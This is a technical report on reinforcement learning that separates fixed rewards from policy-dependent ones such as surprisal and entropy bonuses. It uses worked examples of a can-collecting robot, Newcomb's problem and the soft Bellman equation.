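# Policy-dependent and fixed rewards in reinforcement learning

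## Reward functions, policies and expected return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and over many rounds it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the standard version of the problem, a designer sets in advance how much reward each action earns in each situation, and training searches for a policy that earns a lot. In other cases, the size of the reward depends on the policy as well as on what the agent did.

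A bonus for improbable actions is a simple example of a policy-dependent reward. Suppose two robots collect empty drinks cans in an office. Both have a charged battery, and each can either search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. The first robot's policy gives searching a probability of 0.9, and the second's gives it 0.1. Both robots search. A fixed reward of one point per search would give each robot one point. If the reward is instead minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the robot's policy gave to its action, the first robot receives −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and the second receives −ln 0.1, about 2.30. The second robot's reward is more than twenty times the first's, although the battery, the action and the cans are the same. An observer who didn't know the robots' policies could not calculate either bonus.

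Bonuses like this are standard practice. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes adding the average of this bonus to the task's own reward as a popular way to promote exploration.

### The decision problem

The can-collecting robot comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the model that most of the field works with. A Markov decision process consists of

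- a set of states s (here, the charge of the battery) and a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s,a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states.

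"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. If it matters whether the robot has already been through the kitchen, the state must record that.

A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise. Run a policy from the start and it produces a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of that sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards, R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …, and the expected return of the policy is the average over all the sequences it might produce:

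J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ].

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) lets the reward depend on the next state as well as on s and a. Averaging over the next state gives back a function of s and a, and the expected return stays the same. Grand-Clément also points out that multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the set of best policies, so the scale and zero point of a reward function are arbitrary.

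*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates the environment, which consists only of the states, actions, transitions and starting distribution, from the objective, which is anything that ranks the policies available in that environment. A reward function with a discount factor is one of the seventeen ways of specifying an objective that the paper compares. The surprisal bonus, the extra reward for improbable actions described above, changes the ranking of policies but not the environment. A robot with the bonus has the same office and the same batteries as a robot without it.

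### Return as a weighted sum

Expected return is an average over infinitely many infinite sequences, but we can write it much more simply. Most of the later argument uses this simpler form.

Define the occupancy measure d(s,a) as the discounted number of times a policy is expected to be in state s and take action a:

d(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

A visit at the first step counts as 1, a visit one step later counts as γ, and so on. As an example, the robot's world can be reduced to two states, high battery and low battery. (In Sutton and Barto's fuller version, a search may or may not drain the battery, and a robot whose battery runs out earns −3 and waits for rescue.) With a high battery, the robot can search, which earns 3 and always leaves the battery low, or wait, which earns 1 and leaves it high. With a low battery, it can only recharge, which earns 0 and returns the battery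 to high. The robot starts with a high battery, and γ = 1/2, a steep discount that keeps the fractions simple.

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between searching and waiting. Let H and L be its discounted numbers of visits to the high and low states. The robot reaches the low state only by searching one step earlier. It searches on half of its visits to the high state, and the one-step delay adds another factor of 1/2, so L = H/4. The robot starts in the high state, which contributes 1 to H, and is there again one step after waiting or recharging, so H = 1 + ½(H/2 + L). Solving the two equations gives H = 1.6 and L = 0.4, with searching and waiting each accounting for 0.8 of H. The same method works for the two deterministic policies.

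| With a high battery | d(high, search) | d(high, wait) | d(low, recharge) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Always wait | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The last column comes from multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action and adding up. For the coin-tosser that is 0.8×3 + 0.8×1 + 0.4×0 = 3.2. In general,

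J(π) = Σ d(s,a) R(s,a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. The proof only rearranges terms. The expected reward at step t is the sum over pairs of Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) × R(s,a). Multiply by γᵗ, add over t, and collect everything that multiplies the same R(s,a). What has piled up in front of it is d(s,a).

So under a fixed reward, expected return is linear in occupancy. The return for a weighted average of two occupancy measures is the same weighted average of their returns. In the table, for example, the coin-tosser's counts are exactly 60 per cent of the first row plus 40 per cent of the second, and the coin-tosser's return is 0.6×4 + 0.4×2 = 3.2.

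Return is linear in occupancy but not in the policy's probabilities. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between searching and waiting has a return of 3.2, whereas the average of the returns from always searching (4) and always waiting (2) is 3. The difference arises because a robot that searches more also spends more time recharging, which changes how often it gets to choose. Grand-Clément notes that return can be badly behaved as a function of the policy's probabilities because it involves products of choices made at different states. Rewriting return in terms of occupancy removes these products and loses no information, since dividing d(s,a) by the total occupancy of state s recovers π(a|s), which here is 0.8/1.6 = 1/2.

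Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, multiply the counts above by 1−γ so that they add up to 1, as do Chi and colleagues. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the scaled d(s,a) as the probability that the agent's last step is to take action a in state s, if the run ends after each step with probability 1−γ. With this scaling, the weighted sum equals (1−γ)J rather than J.

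### Why a deterministic policy is always good enough

If there are finitely many states and actions and the reward is a fixed R(s,a), at least one deterministic policy is optimal, even among policies that randomise or depend on the whole past. This is because the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope (a flat-sided solid) whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected return is linear in occupancy, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner.

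In the robot's case the solid is a line segment, with "always search" at one end and "always wait" at the other. The coin-tossing policy lies between them, so its return can't be higher than both of theirs. If searching earned 1.5 instead of 3, all three policies would have a return of 2, and so would a policy with any other weighting of the coin. With a fixed reward, randomising can therefore do as well as the best deterministic policy, but never better.

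### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory come up constantly from here on. All of them use natural logarithms.

The surprisal of an event is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. An event that is certain to happen has surprisal 0, heads on a fair coin has ln 2, or about 0.69, and an event with probability 0.1 has about 2.30. The bonus the two robots received was the surprisal of their own actions, −ln π(a|s).

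Entropy is average surprisal. For a policy in state s it is −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), with the sum over actions. The first robot searches with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1, so its entropy is 0.9×0.105 + 0.1×2.303, or about 0.33. The second robot has these probabilities reversed, so its entropy is also 0.33. The two robots therefore receive the same average bonus in that state, although they receive very different bonuses for searching. A robot that always searches has entropy 0, and one that chooses between two actions with equal probability has the maximum entropy, 0.69.

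KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes. It is the average of the log-ratio ln(p/q), with the outcomes weighted by p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) ).

Let p be the first robot's policy, (0.9, 0.1), and q a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5). The divergence of p from q is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q here gives 0.51. It is infinite if p gives some probability to an outcome that q rules out. When q is uniform, the divergence is the largest possible entropy minus the entropy of p (here 0.693 − 0.325), so penalising a policy for its divergence from a uniform one has the same effect as rewarding it for entropy. Instead of a uniform policy, designers often use a reference policy that training leaves unchanged.

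### Two places for the policy to enter

Expected return always depends on the policy, since otherwise there would be nothing to optimise. This report distinguishes rewards that also depend on the policy from rewards that do not.

Under a fixed reward, π enters J(π) = Σ d(s,a) R(s,a) only through the counts. Change the robot's habits and d changes, while the table of rewards stays at 3, 1 and 0. Put −ln π(a|s) in place of R(s,a) and the formula still holds for each policy, because for any one policy the bonus is also just a table of numbers. But now a change in the robot's habits alters the counts and the table together. (The exact test is to hold everything that happened constant, change the probabilities, and see whether the reward moves.)

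The surprisal bonus makes expected return nonlinear in the occupancy. Suppose the bonus is the simplified robot's only reward. "Always search" and "always wait" both have a return of 0, since every action they take is certain. The coin-tossing policy makes 1.6 discounted visits to the high state and receives ln 2 each time, for a total of about 1.11. It receives no bonus in the low state, where recharging is its only option. Its occupancy is still the 60/40 blend of the other two, so a linear function would give it a return of 0. The argument for a deterministic optimum depends on linearity and therefore no longer holds, and the best policy under this bonus does randomise.

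Milosevic and Scherf describe the general case, in which the objective f is any smooth function of the occupancy measure. The slope of f with respect to d(s,a) is how much f would rise per small increase in d(s,a), and these slopes act as a reward function near the current policy. If f is linear, the slopes are the same for every policy and equal the fixed reward R(s,a). If f is curved, the slopes, and therefore the rewards, depend on the policy.

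Sutton and Barto's textbook counts anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment. This always includes the computation of reward, because it defines the task. The agent may know how its reward is computed, but it must not be able to change that computation. The surprisal bonus doesn't quite fit this account, because although the agent can't change the formula, one of the formula's inputs is the policy, which changes during learning.

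Whether a reward is fixed or policy-dependent has little to do with where it is computed. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, observe that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, and they divide the environment into external and internal parts to account for this. If a robot's own circuits compute a reward from its battery charge, that reward is still fixed, because any policy that brings the battery to the same charge earns the same amount. The surprisal bonus would still be policy-dependent if an engineer computed it on a server in another building, using a copy of the robot's policy.

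## What it means for a reward to depend on the policy

The surprisal bonus is usually called an intrinsic reward, as are bonuses for visiting new places or seeing unexpected things. This label conflates where a reward is computed with what its inputs are, and only the inputs determine whether the reward is policy-dependent.

### Two definitions of intrinsic reward

Singh and colleagues trace the term "intrinsic" to a 1950 psychology paper by Harlow on rhesus monkeys, which worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being fed for it. They argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards don't differ in whether they come from inside or outside the animal. Even the reward signal from food, an extrinsic reward, arises inside the animal. Both kinds of reward also draw on information from inside and outside, since food's appeal depends on hunger and a puzzle's appeal depends on the puzzle itself.

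Singh and colleagues' own account is evolutionary. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, for example by counting its meals, and a search tries thousands of reward functions to find the one whose learners end up fittest. In one experiment, the agents lived on a grid with two boxes, and in one condition no food appeared in the boxes for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function in the search rewarded both eating and opening boxes, so agents with this reward had already learned to find and open the boxes by the time the food arrived. Singh and colleagues call a reward intrinsic if its link to fitness is distant and extrinsic if the link is close, so the difference is one of degree. Their account never refers to the policy's probabilities.

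Engineers tend to use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" more simply. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) call the reward that defines the task extrinsic, which in their Atari games is the change in score. Their agents also contain a second network, which computes an intrinsic reward from the state and the action and adds it to the score. Below, "extrinsic" means supplied by the task or its designer and "intrinsic" means computed inside the agent, except where a source defines them otherwise.

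Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, do define them otherwise. For them a reward is intrinsic if it depends on the policy or on the transition probabilities, and extrinsic if it depends on neither. Their reason is that an intrinsic reward in this sense can change as the agent improves its policy or learns about its environment. The agents they study have no task at all. For taking action a in state s and landing in s′, an agent earns

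−α ln π(a|s) − β ln P(s′|s,a),

where α is a positive weight and β is a weight of zero or more. Improbable actions pay well, and if β is above zero, so do improbable outcomes.

The 2024 definition and the one based on location classify some easy cases differently. Zheng and colleagues' second network is inside the agent, so its output is intrinsic by location, but it is extrinsic by the 2024 definition because the network's only inputs are the state and the action. If an engineer's server sends the agent surprisal bonuses computed from a copy of the policy, the reward is intrinsic by the 2024 definition and extrinsic by location.

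### A test for policy-dependence

The 2024 definition treats the policy and the transition probabilities the same way. But the transition probabilities are part of the environment, and we can vary the policy without changing them.

Take a complete record of a run: every state, action and observation, plus any random numbers that went into training. Keep the environment and the record exactly as they are. Then swap the agent's policy for a different one that could have produced the same record, and work out every reward again. If some swap changes a reward, the reward is policy-dependent. If no swap ever does, it is fixed. (Where the payout is itself random, compare its average.)

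The two can-collecting robots search with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If each has searched three times with a charged battery and is now searching for a fourth time, their records are identical, but their surprisal bonuses are 0.11 and 2.30. The bonus is therefore policy-dependent. If it instead used the probabilities of a reference policy that stays constant throughout training, such as a fair coin, both robots would receive −ln 0.5, or 0.69. This reward is fixed because training doesn't change the probabilities in its formula.

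A reward can depend on the policy through the probabilities of states as well as those of actions. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, give a general formula for entropy-based rewards and point out that it depends on the policy implicitly, through the distribution whose entropy it measures. That distribution can be over actions, which gives the surprisal bonus, or over the states that the policy visits. In the simplified robot world, where every search drains the battery, a robot that always searches spends a third of its discounted time with a low battery, and one that decides by coin toss spends a fifth. A bonus for the surprisal of the current state is therefore ln 3, about 1.10, for the first robot when it reaches a low battery, and ln 5, about 1.61, for the second. Both robots must recharge in that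 state, so the difference comes from how they behave when the battery is high.

In a known environment, the other half of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' reward, −ln P(s′|s,a), is an ordinary fixed reward. Suppose a search drains the battery a quarter of the time. A search that drains it earns −ln 0.25, about 1.39, and one that doesn't earns 0.29. These rewards, and their average of 0.56 per search, are the same for every robot in that office, whatever its policy. The term is still intrinsic by the 2024 definition, because it depends on the transition probabilities.

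The same name can refer to both a policy-dependent reward and a fixed one. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next, and is usually calculated as the average drop in uncertainty about the action once the next state is known. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) splits this quantity into two parts, one of which is the entropy of the agent's actions. If the action probabilities are the agent's own, the reward is policy-dependent. In the simplified robot world, the next state reveals the action, so empowerment when the battery is high equals the policy's entropy, which is 0.33 for a robot that searches nine times in ten and 0.69 for one that searches half the time. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses an older definition, which takes the maximum over all possible action probabilities,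 so every robot gets 0.69 and the reward is fixed.

### Rewards that depend on history or belief

Many exploration bonuses shrink or grow during training without depending on the policy's probabilities. The simplest is a count bonus, a fixed function of history that gives a reward of 1/√N for taking an action in a given state for the Nth time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) lists this version, with a constant multiplier, among several. Both robots are on their fourth search, so both receive 1/√4, or 0.5, however likely each was to search.

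For a given history, a count bonus is the same whatever the policy. People confuse count bonuses with surprisal bonuses because both are larger for things the agent seldom does. After ten decisions with a charged battery, the first robot will typically have searched nine times and will receive 0.32 for its next search, while the second will have searched once and will receive 0.71. The average count bonus therefore depends on the policy, but so does the average of any reward, since the policy affects what happens.

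Singh and colleagues' other experiment used an intrinsic reward of the same type. A simulated bird hunted for worms in a small maze, and each time the bird ate one, a new worm appeared at a random dead end. The best reward function gave a small reward for eating and a much larger one for taking an action that the bird had not recently taken in that place. Birds with this reward function ate several orders of magnitude more than birds rewarded only for eating, which tended to get stuck. The larger reward depends on the bird's history, because it is based on how many steps ago the bird last took the same action there.

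History-dependent rewards break the standard model's rule that a reward function R(s,a) must always give the same reward for the same state and action. A count bonus, for example, shrinks each time the action is repeated in that state. Lidayan and colleagues write such bonuses as F(h), a function of the whole history h, and note that adding one to the task reward generally doesn't give a valid reward function for the original decision process. Including the history in the state fixes this. "High battery, three searches so far" and "high battery, four searches so far" are then different states with different rewards, so the task reward plus the bonus is a reward function in the usual sense. A deterministic policy is then good enough again, provided it can use the history.

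An agent can also condense its history into a belief, which is a set of probabilities over how its environment might work. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. In nine cases out of ten the weed is the best food around, and in the tenth there is something better on a neighbouring bush. The caterpillar's uncertainty has an entropy of 0.33 before it explores, and zero once it has eaten from the bush and knows which case it is in. If the reward for information gained is the drop in entropy, the reward for this discovery is 0.33. Every caterpillar that starts with the same prior and sees the same things gets the same reward, however likely it was to explore. Caron and colleagues accordingly make the agent's belief part of the state and treat intrinsic reward as a function of that belief.

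Surprise about observations works the same way. Viteri and colleagues define it as −log q(o|h,a), where q is the probability that Bayes' rule gives to observation o after history h and action a, starting from a stated prior. Suppose one of a robot's three earlier searches drained its battery, and its prior treated every possible rate of draining as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (1+1)/(3+2), or 0.4, that the fourth search will drain it. If it does, the surprise is −ln 0.4, about 0.92, for either robot. This number depends on the prior, the history, the action and the observation, but not on the policy.

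In larger problems, a neural network often predicts the next state, and the bonus is the distance between its prediction and the actual next state. This error falls as the network learns. Here the record must include the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, because two networks trained on the same experience can end up with different errors. Once these are in the record, changing the policy alone does not change the error, so the bonus is fixed. The exception is when the predictor shares layers with the policy network, because an update intended for the policy can then also change the predictor.

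The 2024 definition doesn't classify these rewards cleanly. A bonus for surprise depends on a forecast of the next state, which is an estimate of the transition probabilities and changes as the agent learns about the environment, so the bonus is intrinsic by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' stated reason. A count bonus is harder to classify because it changes with learning, but its formula contains neither the policy nor the transition probabilities. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do contrast their agents with ones that seek novelty or minimise prediction errors, whose motivation depends on experience. That contrast is close to the one between policy-dependent and history-dependent rewards, but their definition of "intrinsic" doesn't divide rewards the same way.

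### When somebody revises the rule

Some rewards change because the rule for computing them changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then favours outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers may retrain the reward model as the outputs change. An answer that first scored 0.8 might score 0.3 after retraining if raters had come to dislike answers of that type.

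Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes revising a rule from feeding new inputs into a constant one. A bonus that follows one formula while the agent's belief changes is a constant rule with a changing input, and a retrained reward model is a revised rule. This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between fixed and policy-dependent rewards. The formula −ln π(a|s) is policy-dependent even though it is never revised. The retrained reward model is fixed given a record of every output and rating. Swapping the policy while keeping that record changes nothing, because the same ratings produce the same reward model and the same score of 0.3. The policy mattered only by determining which outputs the raters saw.

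That verdict holds only if the record is complete. If the record contained only the final answer, the score for that answer could change under a different policy, because the raters would have seen different answers earlier on. Similarly, a reward for agreeing with the majority of a language model's other answers is fixed given the whole batch, but not given one answer alone. We therefore have to specify what the record covers before the test can give a definite result.

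A revision can also use the policy's probabilities directly. Bahrpeyma includes the current policy in the information an update may use, and Zheng and colleagues' method is an example. Their intrinsic reward is a function of state and action that stays fixed between revisions, so replacing the current policy doesn't change it. But the method revises that function by calculating how a change in the reward would have changed the policy, and hence the game score. This calculation uses the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. The reward therefore depends on the policy over the whole run, because the function would now be different if earlier policies had assigned different probabilities to the same recorded actions.

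### Whether history already determines the policy

One could object that the policy itself depends on history. A learning algorithm turns experience into a policy, so if we know the algorithm and its random numbers, we can determine the policy from the history, and −ln π(a|s) is also a function of history. Lidayan and colleagues let F(h) depend on the learning algorithm's internal state, on the grounds that the history contains all the information this state could reflect. They list entropy bonuses alongside count bonuses and prediction error.

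For a single learner with known code, the objection is correct, and the test can't be applied because each history goes with only one policy. But finding the best policy means comparing policies, and many different policies could have produced the same history. The function F would also have to contain the learning algorithm. Two learners with different step sizes can have identical experiences but end up with different policies, and so receive different surprisal bonuses for the same action. Their count bonuses are the same, because 1/√N can be computed without any information about either learner.

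Lidayan and colleagues' experiments include an entropy bonus that is a function of history. Their learner faced 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, and it also received ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. It went back and forth between the right lever and the others. With natural logarithms, an agent that rotates through ten different levers, including the right one, averages about 24 per step, compared with 10 for always pulling the right lever. If the rotation is strict, the agent takes every action with certainty given what it remembers, so a surprisal bonus would be zero. A fixed reward can depend on how varied the agent's actions are, but not on the probabilities with which the policy chose them.

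### Environments that respond to the policy

The environment can also make rewards depend on the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of driverless cars. A single cautious journey is safer than an aggressive one, because other drivers don't know which style the car has chosen that day. But once drivers learn that a type of car is always cautious, they cut in front of it, and journeys take longer. The outcome therefore depends on the car's policy, through its reputation, as well as on what it does at a given junction.

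Bell and colleagues model such cases by adding the policy as an input to both the reward function and the transition probabilities. They name the model after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the puzzle, you can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In their version, the predictor responds to the probabilities in your policy, and the rewards are smaller numbers. Let p be the probability that your policy takes only the opaque box. Taking only that box gives a reward of 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, for an average of 10p. Taking both gives 15 with probability p and otherwise 5, for an average of 5 + 10p.

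If one player takes one box with p = 0.9 and another does so with p = 0.1, their expected rewards for that same action are 9 and 1. The reward is therefore policy-dependent, although it comes entirely from the environment. By the 2024 definition, the money in the boxes would be an intrinsic reward. In most versions of the puzzle, the predictor forecasts the actual choice with a fixed accuracy instead of responding to the probabilities. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions.

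In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one under any given policy. But a policy that takes one box with probability p earns an average of p × 10p + (1−p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to take one box every time. A learner that estimates the value of each action separately and favours the highest will find that taking both boxes pays more, whatever its current policy. It therefore shifts towards taking both, until it earns 5 instead of 10. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is a best action given that same policy. The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, so the learner cannot settle on the best policy.

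In a second puzzle, Death in Damascus, the best policy randomises. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who knows your policy, goes where he expects to find you. In Bell and colleagues' version, if you stay with probability p, the average reward is 10(1−p) for staying and 10p for fleeing. The policy's average reward is therefore 20p(1−p), which is highest, at 5, when you choose by a fair coin toss. Always choosing the same city gives an average of 0. Newcomb's problem has a deterministic best policy, so when rewards depend on the policy, the best policy may randomise but doesn't have to.

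Whether the reward depends on the policy also depends on what the record includes. If the record includes what the predictor put in the opaque box, the payout is a fixed function of the contents and the choice, and the policy affects the probability that the box is full. The same applies to the driverless car if the record shows every driver who cut in. Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has a single state and leaves the contents out of the record, so the reward itself depends on the policy.

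The environment can also run the agent's program to determine the reward. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent after each action to check whether it would have taken the same action if all its earlier rewards had been zero. The reward is 1 if so and −1 if not. Two agents with identical histories can therefore receive opposite rewards, because they would have acted differently from each other if their earlier rewards had been zero.

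The table sorts the examples by where the reward comes from and by the result of the test. The test uses complete records, except in Newcomb's problem, where the record omits the contents of the box.

| | Fixed | Policy-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic: supplied by the task or designer | Points per can; a game score; a reward model retrained on recorded outputs and ratings | Payouts in Newcomb's problem; a reward that depends on a simulation of the agent |
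| Intrinsic: computed inside the agent | Count bonus; Bayesian surprise; a separate network's prediction error; −ln P(s′\|s,a) in a known environment; −ln of a constant reference policy's probability | Surprisal bonus −ln π(a\|s); surprisal of a state under the policy's own pattern of visits |

Many rewards in use add fixed terms to policy-dependent ones, and one policy-dependent term makes the sum policy-dependent unless another term cancels it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' reward is such a sum, and so is a per-action penalty for departing from a reference policy, ln π(a|s) minus the logarithm of the reference policy's probability. If the reference policy is a fair coin, the penalty for searching is 0.59 for the first robot and −1.61 for the second, whose reward therefore rises. The reference policy contributes the same 0.69 to both penalties, so the difference between them comes entirely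 from ln π(a|s).

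## How the surprisal bonus changes the best policy

Most agents that receive a surprisal bonus also have a task, so each action earns its task reward plus −α ln π(a|s), where the temperature α weights the bonus. The best policy then gives some probability to every available action, including the bad ones.

### One decision

Suppose an agent makes a single choice, and action i earns a task reward of rᵢ. If the agent takes action i with probability pᵢ, its expected total is

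Σ pᵢ (rᵢ − α ln pᵢ).

We want the probabilities that maximise this total, and they must add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, handles that constraint. At the best policy, a little extra probability must raise the total at the same rate λ whichever action receives it. Otherwise the agent could do better by moving probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. The rate for action i is the derivative of its term in the sum, so

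rᵢ − α ln pᵢ − α = λ.

The lone −α appears because making an action likelier also shrinks the bonus for taking it. It is the same for every action, so ln pᵢ equals rᵢ/α minus a constant, and therefore

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(rⱼ/α).

This rule is called the softmax. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives rᵢ − α ln pᵢ = α ln Z. Every action therefore has the same total of reward plus bonus, α ln Z, which is also the value of the decision. This policy is the best one because any other probabilities q give an expected total that is lower by α KL(q‖p).

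If a robot earns 1 for searching and 0 for waiting, and α = 1, then Z = e + 1 ≈ 3.718. The best policy therefore searches with probability 2.718/3.718 ≈ 0.731.

| Policy | Expected task reward | Expected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.193 |
| Search with probability 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |

The best policy waits 26.9 per cent of the time, even though waiting earns no task reward. The bonus is 1.313 for waiting and 0.313 for searching, and this gap exactly makes up for the difference in task reward.

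Lowering the temperature α brings the policy closer to the optimum for the task reward alone. At α = 0.1 the robot waits about once in 22,000 decisions, and at α = 10 it searches with probability 0.525. But the best policy randomises at every temperature above zero, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) notes. The scale of the rewards also affects the best policy, which it does not do under a fixed reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving α, and raises the probability of searching from 0.731 to 0.881.

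### Many decisions

When one decision leads to another, the agent must also consider where each action takes it. Let V(s) be the largest return the agent can expect from state s onwards, and let Q(s,a) be the return from taking action a there and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Without a bonus, V(s) is simply the largest Q(s,a). This relation between the value of a state and the values of its successors is the Bellman equation. With the bonus, each state poses the one-decision problem again, with Q(s,a) in place of the reward, so

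V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

This is the soft Bellman equation. It works because the bonus in each state depends only on the policy's probabilities in that state. V(s′) already includes all later rewards and bonuses, so the agent can treat it as a given number when it chooses.

Other bonuses that use only the current state's probabilities also allow a recursion of this kind. But the surprisals of successive steps also add up to the surprisal of the whole path. For example, if a path has two steps, each with probability 1/2, then each step has surprisal ln 2, and the path has probability 1/4 and surprisal ln 4 = 2 ln 2. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that positive multiples of surprisal are the only smooth, decreasing functions of probability whose averages always add up like this.

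A bonus for visiting rare states depends on how the policy behaves in other states. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) defines a "policy-dependent reward" that includes bonuses for both rare actions and rare states, r(s,a) − α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the policy visits s. Because of the last term, the value of the next state no longer contains all the information the agent needs to choose an action.

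*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that, for the surprisal bonus alone, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution whenever γ is below 1, and that this solution is the optimal value. One can find it by guessing a value for every state and applying the equation repeatedly, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The simplified robot from earlier earns 3 for searching and 1 for waiting, must recharge after every search, and has γ = 1/2. With α = 1, the equation gives V(high) = 4.46 and V(low) = 2.23. Searching is worth 3 + 2.23/2 = 4.12 and waiting is worth 1 + 4.46/2 = 3.23, so the robot searches with probability 0.71. Its expected return is 4.46, with 3.57 from the task and 0.89 from the bonus. If it always searched, it would get 4 from the task and nothing from the bonus.

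The bonus makes the robot randomize between searching and waiting, and it also favors actions that leave the robot a choice later. Without the bonus, searching is worth 4 and waiting 3, and a softmax over these values would search with probability 0.731. The actual probability is lower, at 0.708, because the robot gives up some task reward now for more entropy later. If it waits, its battery stays high and it will have another choice at the next step, whereas with a low battery it can only recharge.

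### The price of having only one option

This preference for future choices can be strong. Suppose one room has four equivalent actions and no task reward, and a second room has only one action. With α = 1, the best policy in the first room picks uniformly and receives a bonus of ln 4, or 1.386, at every step. The second room gives no bonus, so its value is higher only if its task reward exceeds 1.386 a step. If its task reward is 1 a step and γ = 0.9, its value is 10, compared with 13.86 for the first room. An agent in a doorway between the two enters the room with no task reward with probability 0.97.

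Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, describe a case in which two routes earn the same task reward. One action ends the task at once. A second leads to a state with n further actions, all of which earn nothing and end the task. Without discounting, the state with n actions is worth α ln n, and the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n+1), or one time in ten when n is 9.

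Their other example has one exit and n loops that lead back to the same state. Every action has a reward of −1, and α = 1. The agent leaves with probability 1 − n/e at each step, which is 0.26 for two loops. For three loops the formula gives a negative number, because the bonus for choosing among the loops exceeds the penalty for taking one, and the value of staying grows without limit. Discounting keeps the value finite, but the bonus still favours staying. Mohammadpour and colleagues also tested a grid where each step had a reward of −1 and each extra dimension added two actions, with γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 0.4. The time to reach the goal became very large above six dimensions.

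### How many actions are there?

The number of actions depends partly on how a designer describes the problem. If the robot that earns 1 for searching and 0 for waiting has two buttons for waiting that do the same thing, Z becomes e + 2, and the probability of searching falls from 0.731 to 2.718/4.718 = 0.576. The value of the decision rises from 1.313 to 1.551, although the robot can't do anything new. With three buttons for waiting, it waits more often than it searches. Under a fixed reward, duplicate buttons would make no difference.

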